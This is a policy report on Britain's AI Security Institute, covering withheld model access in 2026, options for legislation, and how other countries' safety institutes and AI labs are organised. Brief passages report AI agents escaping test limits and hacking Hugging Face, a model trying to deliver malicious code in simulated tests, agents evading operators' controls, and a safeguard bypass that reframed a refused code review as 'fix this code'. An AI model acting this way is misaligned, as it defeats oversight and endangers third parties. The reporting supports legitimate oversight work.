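Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the Financial Times reported that it had not given the model to AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some officials suspected that the US government had asked for the exclusion, but had no confirmation. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as soon as possible.

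De Zoete confirmed the gap that month in a letter to Byrne, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint reported. On this view, missing one model matters less if testers see another that is about as capable. Testing a comparably capable model works fairly well for measuring what AI can do, but badly for measuring how a particular model behaves. In the institute's simulated hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders almost twice as often as GPT-6 Astra.

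The wider dispute began on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. AISI had early access to GPT-6 Astra, so either American testers had seen that model first or the policy was newer than the official suggested. Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro, and British ministers have never confirmed losing access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

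On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Bloomberg called the outcome a reversal of American policy, in a report carried by NDTV Profit.

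The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request, however, had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute provided better evidence of access on 23 October, when it published test results for Mythos 5.1. Only approved partners could use that model, so Anthropic had probably given the institute access by then. A test seven weeks after launch can still find faults, but too late to warn anyone before the model is in use.

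| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before launch? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Yes | Minister's statement in the Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes | De Zoete's letter and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | De Zoete's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Politico's unnamed sources |
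| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Under test by 12 October | Narayan's speech |

Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", and he did not claim that the agreement was permanent.

### Keeping the system voluntary

The argument for leaving the institute without legal powers is that it depends on companies' cooperation. Most developers of leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Besides a copy of the model, testers need the developer to switch off filters, answer questions and fix the problems they find. On this view, companies will do that more willingly for scientists who cannot punish them. If so, legal powers could leave the institute with less help than it gets now.

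The European Union offers some support for the idea that companies cooperate more readily with an institute that has no power over them. The EU's AI Office can legally demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but RUSI found that companies are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. This evidence is weak, because RUSI did not say how often companies had refused. Having no such power may encourage companies to cooperate, but the AI Security Institute still lost access to Mythos 5.1 once a company had a stronger reason to refuse.

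Companies disagree about the voluntary system too. Booth-Smith told MPs that safety rules should be mandatory, and Duff Gordon wanted some binding requirements, starting with incident reports. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind preferred to work on standards, while Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already has regulators for particular sectors. Booth-Smith's and Duff Gordon's companies, two of the institute's most important partners, would therefore find it awkward to end cooperation just because Parliament passed a law, though they might object to what was in it.

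### A legal right of access

Parliament could require any developer that sells a model in Britain to let the institute test it first. One advantage is that nobody would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The company would still decide whether to release the model, but it could not refuse independent testing. Ministers would also no longer have to bargain for access to each generation of models.

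Such a law would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. It would have covered Opus 5.5, but Anthropic might then have faced Britain demanding the model while Washington asked it to wait. If Washington turned its request into an export-control order, Anthropic could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain. British users would then wait longer for new models, which the government might accept in exchange for testing but businesses probably would not.

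A right to test finished products would also miss much of what happens inside the companies. Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine internal data on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI. Byrne asked for the report without its redactions. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing passages could help competitors, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

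Byrne replied the same day, asking for the full report in confidence by 11 December. An access law would help him only if it covered documents and models in internal use, and companies would object to this far more than to a test of a product they were about to sell.

### A power to say no

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that AISI "is not a regulator" and identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no powers to halt a release. The committee would keep the institute as a scientific adviser and create a separate regulator. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or ban a release and suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House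 of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

The case for this is that a test has little value if nobody has to act on a bad result. The committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A model's weights also can't be recalled once they are published, so any block has to come before release.

But a licence implies that someone can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. In its November letter to Burnham, AISI wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A regulator that demanded proof of safety might have to reject every advanced model, while accepting weaker evidence would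 risk approving models that later caused harm. Refusing a licence in Britain would also not stop people from downloading an open model published abroad.

The American order in June is an example of a government blocking a model quickly. Officials acted after researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the research, wrote that Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its answers into scripts that tested the fixes. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that 42 security specialists argued in an open letter that other models had similar abilities and that the order mainly took good tools away from defenders. The signatories disagreed about whether to regulate AI, but wanted any controls to follow scientific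 evaluation and an open process.

A power to pause a release for a fixed period, with published reasons, would avoid part of this problem. The regulator would need evidence of a specific danger instead of proof that a model was safe, and the company could fix the fault and try again. The loss of cooperation is harder to avoid. Separating the regulator from the institute would let scientists keep talking to companies without threatening them, but a company would still know that a bad result could block a launch, and it might share only what the law required. Parliament could reduce that risk by making access compulsory at the same time, so that companies could not avoid a pause by refusing tests.

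The campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to go further than any of this. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban developing or using AI systems that it classes as superintelligent, and create powers to monitor for them. The ban would settle what risk is acceptable for one category of system, but it would require a legal definition of superintelligence and bind only developers within reach of British law.

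### Where legislation stands

In early December 2026, no Act gave the institute access to models or gave anyone the power to block them. The government had at one stage been drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, but had not introduced it. When a Liberal Democrat MP asked in May what had happened to the AI bill, Narayan talked about the government's action plan for AI instead.

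On 4 September 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action and criticised AI developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This is softer than the "point of use" answer he gave in January, but it does not commit him to any action.

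Byrne's committee has asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The government usually replies to committee reports within two months, so it will probably respond by mid-January 2027.

The government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the bill will toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall on organisations that might be attacked. They would help Britain withstand an AI-assisted attack but would not give AISI a right to test the model used in it.

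### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main proposal, which he put to MPs on 30 November, is for the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its four principles would be that people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

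In early December the compact was a proposal with no published text. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the institute was to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and leaders would be asked to agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. Downing Street announced no penalties for countries or companies that ignored the principles. Byrne's committee wants a convention instead, and is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027.

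Of these options, only an agreement could deal directly with the cause of the September dispute. Britain cannot order the White House to share American models, but the United States could promise to give trusted foreign testers access. China is also in the G20, so an agreement could in principle cover the developers of the most widely used open models too.

The main obstacle is the American president, Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, WSOC-TV reported. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, promised to work towards a shared understanding of AI's risks, and companies promised access, but these promises did not prevent the disputes of 2026.

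The compact could still be useful if the United States refused to sign it. Other governments could write the institute's standards into their own laws or require them in public contracts. A developer that wanted to sell in several large markets would then have a commercial reason to accept independent testing, even if American law didn't require it. That would give AISI more leverage than Britain has alone, but an American export-control order could still override it.

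## How are other countries' AI safety institutes set up?

Most governments that have set up an AI testing body since the Bletchley Park summit of 2023 have made it an adviser that tests models with developers' agreement. The European Union instead gave its AI Office the power to demand information, test models and fine their developers. The United States can cut off Britain's access to American models, but its own testing body is much smaller than Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and has no greater power over companies.

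Governments have also put these institutes in different kinds of organisation. The American one belongs to a standards agency, the Canadian one to an industry department and Singapore's to a university. The host affects who sets the institute's priorities, who sees its results and whether anyone senior acts on them.

### The American centre

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for industry. NIST formally established it as the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST is not a regulator, so companies had little reason to fear the institute.

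Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Peter Kyle removed "safety" from the British institute's name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as continuing the institute's core mission. But IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Lutnick shifted the mandate towards national security and foreign AI. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

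NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre leads unclassified tests of what AI can do in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and assesses systems made by America's adversaries, including any hidden backdoors. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This duty gives it a stake in how foreign regulators treat the companies whose models it tests.

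Companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, as they do with AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, which promised access before and after release but were not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

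### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI's budget for 2026 depends on which funds are counted. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress allowed it up to $10 million, with no minimum. NIST put the centre's existing budget at $11 million. IFP counted $15 million because it added half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The loan will not be available in 2027, so the centre will have less to spend unless Congress gives it more.

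In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requested another $16 million and 34 new positions for CAISI, which would bring the center's total to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a slide presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), put the total at $28 million. The increase for CAISI was the only one in a request that would otherwise have cut NIST's spending. About $11 million of the increase would pay for faster testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST aimed to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

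IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it, and $26 million for a limited version. IFP based these figures partly on the staffing of AISI and similar organisations, which assumes that the American body should resemble the British one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to put the centre into law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, agreed in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

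NIST's budget documents list 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in 2026, with no separate staff figure for CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would mean the American centre had fewer than about 65 people.

The US center for AI safety has had little stable leadership. Transformer reported that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

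In June 2026 the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help the whole research community, citing the centre's reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. He also wrote that the work was moving to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, which Trump's executive order of 2 June had told to measure advanced models' hacking abilities in secret. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

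The ban is probably narrower than some reports suggested. CAISI's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the Wall Street Journal reported the order. In October the centre joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. That month its partnership with the data company Scale AI also published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale found that models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These publications fit a ban that mainly covers findings about American companies' models, which are the findings the American public most needs.

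The US government has also kept the rules for its own reviews secret. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which agencies see new models before release. The groups ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

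### The bill to put CAISI into law

The Commerce Department created CAISI by its own decision, and a later commerce secretary could close it. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a basis in law. He introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Five Republicans and two Democrats had co-sponsored it.

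The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the text published shortly before the bill's introduction, would keep the centre inside NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Companies would still decide whether to sign testing agreements. The centre would have no power to regulate, and no government could regulate a company using information that the company had given the centre. Freedom of information law would not cover that information. These terms follow the same reasoning as the argument for leaving AISI without powers.

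Under the bill, the centre's director would join any White House process on AI policy, and could send advice directly to the National Security Council and exchange staff with institutes in countries that are not adversaries. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal federal pay rules. Congress would receive a yearly report on the centre's budget and goals, whereas Britain's Parliament gets no such report from AISI.

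The bill would authorise a modest $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to vote the actual sum each year. Transformer reported that some members wanted to authorise much more, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so the bill would not by itself make the centre start publishing evaluations of American models.

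Other proposals go further. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a broader bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move the centre out of NIST and have it license the private auditors that developers would have to hire, according to Transformer. On 10 November the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give models to the NSA before release, and could generally launch them only after acting on its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would normally have 30 days, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

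Bills that have not become law when the current US Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress while Trump remains president. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects both parties to support some rules for frontier models but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

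### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in January 2024 inside the department responsible for digital policy. Its officials study the most capable models and enforce the rules on them in the AI Act of 2024, which covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Britain and the United States have avoided combining these two roles.

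The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed in 2024. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

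If officials suspect a problem, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If these are not enough, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93 it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

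A developer can launch a model in the EU without getting a licence from the office or waiting for it to run tests, so the office's powers serve mainly to deter companies from breaking the rules.

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime the office relied on softer tools, mainly a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that shows developers how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A fine was unlikely in the four months between the start of enforcement and early December 2026, because officials would normally have to request information, assess it and hear the company's defence first.

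In April 2026 Anthropic gave AISI early access to test Claude Mythos Preview but did not give it to the EU's AI Office, despite the EU's legal powers and strong interest. This was a weak test of the European approach, because enforcement was still months away and Anthropic was not offering the model to the public. A better test will come when a company first launches a powerful model in Europe and resists a request to examine it.

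### Canada's split institute

Canada divided its institute between civil servants and independent researchers. François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The innovation department leads it. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, runs projects that ministers and officials choose (Brooks, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

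The other half of the work goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that has run the national AI strategy since 2017. The government gave it C$27 million to fund research that scientists propose themselves. A committee with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes guides the programme, which must support priorities identified by Canada's AI safety institute (CIFAR, 2024).

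In 2025 CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). That is less than half of the C$5.4 million a year that CIFAR's grant would average over five years, which is common in a programme's first year. One project is building a tool to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and another is studying the risks that companion chatbots pose to vulnerable users. The programme also covers bias and discrimination, which Kyle removed from AISI's remit in 2025.

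The split gives researchers some protection from a minister who wants different results, because CIFAR and its committee stand between them. It also leaves the government with a small team. If all the money outside CIFAR's share went to official work, the team would have C$4.6 million a year (roughly £2.5 million), about 4% of AISI's budget.

A team of that size could not test many unreleased models in depth. When the Canadian institute opened, the government had not decided whether to seek access to models before their release, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business publication. The institute's description of its work, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), mentions joint tests with other countries and guidance for developers, but not testing before release.

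Canada's 2026 AI strategy included C$50 million for the institute (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). This appears to be new money, because *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) listed the institute among the organisations sharing more than C$200 million of new commitments. On 3 December Evan Solomon, the AI minister, promised it another C$2 million for research on defending against cyber-attacks, days after an apparent attack on federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

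Canada is willing to spend much more than this on safety research elsewhere. In September 2026 Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design a safer kind of AI and is led by Yoshua Bengio, who advises AISI.

### Six other forms

In February 2024, Japan set up its AI safety institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an arm's-length body of the economy ministry. Several ministries work through the institute, which mainly writes guides on how to test AI.

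South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research organisation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives a national AI safety research institute a basis in law, which Britain and the United States have not done. The science ministry, rather than the institute, enforces the Act.

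In May 2024 Singapore's government named an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million of public money. Using an existing centre was quick and cheap, and it put the institute among researchers who could publish, but further from ministers and the security services.

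India's government announced in January 2025 that universities and research organisations would share the work of its AI safety institute in a "hub and spoke" network under the national AI programme, rather than in a single laboratory.

France also avoided creating a new legal body. Its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, began in early 2025 as a joint effort by four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly coordinate them. This makes France's setup the closest to Britain's new arrangement, though INESIA's experts still belong to their home organisations.

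Australia announced only in November 2025 that it would open an institute inside its industry department. It set aside A$29.9 million for the institute in its National AI Plan.

Of the ten bodies compared in the table, only the EU's can legally demand to test a model. The table includes years because several budgets changed during 2026.

| Body | Host | Basis in law | Money per year | Staff | Official source of the figures |
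|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Cabinet Office | None | £66m (2026) | About 200 (2026) | AISI's web page and job advert |
| US CAISI | NIST, a standards agency | None; bill in Congress | $11m (2026) | Unknown | NIST's budget request for 2027 |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision and AI Act (2024) | Unknown | More than 125 (2025) | European Commission's web page |
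| Canadian institute | Innovation department, with CIFAR | None | C$10m (average over five years from 2024) | Unknown | Government of Canada's launch announcement |
| Japan | Information technology agency | None | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| South Korea | Public research organisation | AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Singapore | University | None | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| India | Network of institutions | None | Unknown | Unknown | – |
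| France | Four existing bodies | None | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Australia | Industry department | None | Unknown; A$29.9m in total (2025) | Unknown | National AI Plan |

These budgets pay for different things. More than half of the Canadian institute's original budget goes to research grants, and many of the AI Office's staff are lawyers and policy officials who write and enforce rules. AISI spends most of its money on its own testing and research. Even so, no other national institute with a known budget has one close to the size of AISI's.

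### The international network

Governments announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India were not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. They dropped "Safety" from this title too, although Canada's official page still uses the old name.

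The network has no treaty, no institute-sized staff and no power over companies. Its most useful work has been a series of joint tests to check whether institutes get the same results when they measure the same thing. In 2024, Britain, the United States and Singapore ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B that tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages.

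A larger exercise in 2025 tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore's institute led it, and members translated more than 6,000 prompts for use in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models. The prompts covered five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property theft and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. An AI system judged each answer, and people who spoke the language reviewed the results.

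The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the kind of harm. The automated judge also disagreed with the human reviewers more often in some cases than in others, so an institute that relied on it alone could reach the wrong conclusion about a language its staff did not speak. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request that is plainly dangerous in one culture can be puzzling in another. A single country would have struggled to make these findings about how to test, since few institutes employ speakers of all ten languages.

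In a later exercise that tested AI agents, Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking.

The joint tests could use open-weight models because nobody needs a company's permission to run them. Access to unreleased models depends on each country's own agreements, and joining the network does not give a country more access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, although Britain and the United States both belonged to the network.

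Some countries have made agreements in pairs. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). CIFAR has also put C$1 million into AISI's Alignment Project, which gives four Canadian teams up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). These deals are narrower than a ten-member network, but each partner knows what it will get.

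Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a stronger body, a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. When asked on 3 December whether countries had agreed to create it, Solomon said only that Canada was working with its allies.

### Standards body, regulator or centre of government

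The American experience is a reason not to leave an institute deep inside a standards body. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models. CAISI, the American institute, is part of that department and appears to have tested at least one of the models days earlier. Yet Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. The department exists to promote economic growth, which can also conflict with finding fault in the products of leading American companies.

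Being part of a standards agency helps CAISI because NIST's scientists have long experience of measurement and companies are used to working with them. Distance from the president should also make it easier to publish unwelcome results, but it reduced CAISI's influence without protecting it from the White House, which removed one director and stopped the centre's reports.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Britain accepted the same trade-off in July 2026, when Andy Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. AISI has kept publishing since then, including an embarrassing account of its own July incident, so a testing body can work near the head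 of government without being silenced.

Britain also has the better record of published findings. Transformer reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their 2026 models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, because CAISI could have reported its findings privately or tested in classified settings. Another explanation is that AISI has about six times CAISI's funding. With more money, CAISI might have done as well from inside NIST.

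Unlike either model, a regulator can act when a company refuses a request, but companies may then cooperate less willingly. South Korea puts its scientists in a research institute and enforcement in a ministry, with a legal basis for each. This arrangement resembles what Liam Byrne's committee has proposed for Britain. No country has yet shown whether the scientists would still learn as much once their findings could reach the enforcers.

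## How do other countries run national AI research labs?

Most governments that fund AI research, as opposed to safety testing, do so through universities. Canada supports three institutes in different cities, the United States gives grants to 29 university-led institutes, and Switzerland's two federal universities train an open model on a public supercomputer. China has also set up institutes outside its universities, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

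### Four ways to organise research

Canada's 2017 AI strategy gave the charity CIFAR the job of attracting and training scientists, according to the *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* from ISED, the federal innovation department. The strategy funded three non-profit institutes: Amii in Edmonton, which University of Alberta researchers had started in 2002; Mila in Montreal, which had grown out of Yoshua Bengio's group; and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which opened in 2017. Each has a board that appoints its chief executive.

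Most of the institutes' scientists are professors on a university's payroll. CIFAR supports about 130 of them as "Canada CIFAR AI Chairs", who get five years of flexible funding and choose their own topics. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, the government promised to raise the number to nearly 200. About half of each institute's income comes from the federal government, and the rest comes from provinces, companies and fees.

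In the US, a national AI institute is a group of universities funded by a grant. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science outside medicine, to lead the institutes programme, according to NITRD's *FY25 National AI Institutes*. NSF picks broad themes, and universities compete with detailed proposals. The lead university nominates the professor who will direct the institute, and the researchers keep their university jobs. Waters (2025) reported in *NSF Invests $100 Million in National AI Research Institutes* that NSF announced $100 million in July 2025 for five institutes and a coordinating hub, with the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel as partners. About 1,000 academics, students and staff work at the 29 institutes, according to AI Institutes' *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes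 and NSF AIVO*.

Each new AI institute funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gets about $4 million a year for four to five years (Griffin, 2026, *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*). It must then win a renewal or close. A company called Granted, which sells software to grant applicants, compared three older institutes. NSF renewed those led by Georgia Tech and MIT but not one on weather and climate led by the University of Oklahoma. The two renewed institutes had long lists of publications, datasets and graduates, and both proposed a new problem for the second phase. Three cases are too few to prove that NSF decides this way, but the renewal competition does force each institute to account for its first five years.

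The programme also depends on what Congress gives NSF each year. President Trump's request for 2027 would cut the agency's budget by more than half, to $4 billion, according to George Mason University. Congress largely rejected similar cuts for 2026, according to APS News (2026).

American academics apply for computing power separately. In January 2024 NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contribute computing time, data and models to it. NAIRR does no research of its own, so its nearest British equivalent is the AI Research Resource. In 2026 NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional computing hubs.

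Switzerland's two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), without creating a large new organisation. Professors and research scientists lead its projects. The ETH Board, the government-appointed body that oversees both universities, helps fund the projects.

BAAI is the least like the British university labs. China's science ministry and the Beijing city government backed its founding in 2018, together with Peking University, Tsinghua University and companies including Baidu and Xiaomi. A council oversees its president, Wang Zhongyuan, who came from the technology industry. BAAI employs its own researchers and has also funded academics who keep their university posts. Outsiders know little about its finances or how the government judges its work.

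| | Canada's three institutes | US institutes | Swiss AI Initiative | BAAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | Each institute's board | Universities, with NSF's approval | The two universities | Its council |
| Income | About half federal; the rest from provinces, companies and fees | Mostly federal, some from companies | Mostly public, largely as computing time | Public and private; shares unknown |
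| Who chooses the topics | Mainly professors | NSF sets themes; universities propose projects | Researchers, within the initiative | BAAI, within government priorities |
| Researchers' employer | Mostly universities | Universities | Universities and CSCS | BAAI or universities |
| Review | Government evaluation | Yearly reports and renewal competitions | No public evaluation known | Unknown |

### How Canada evaluated its strategy

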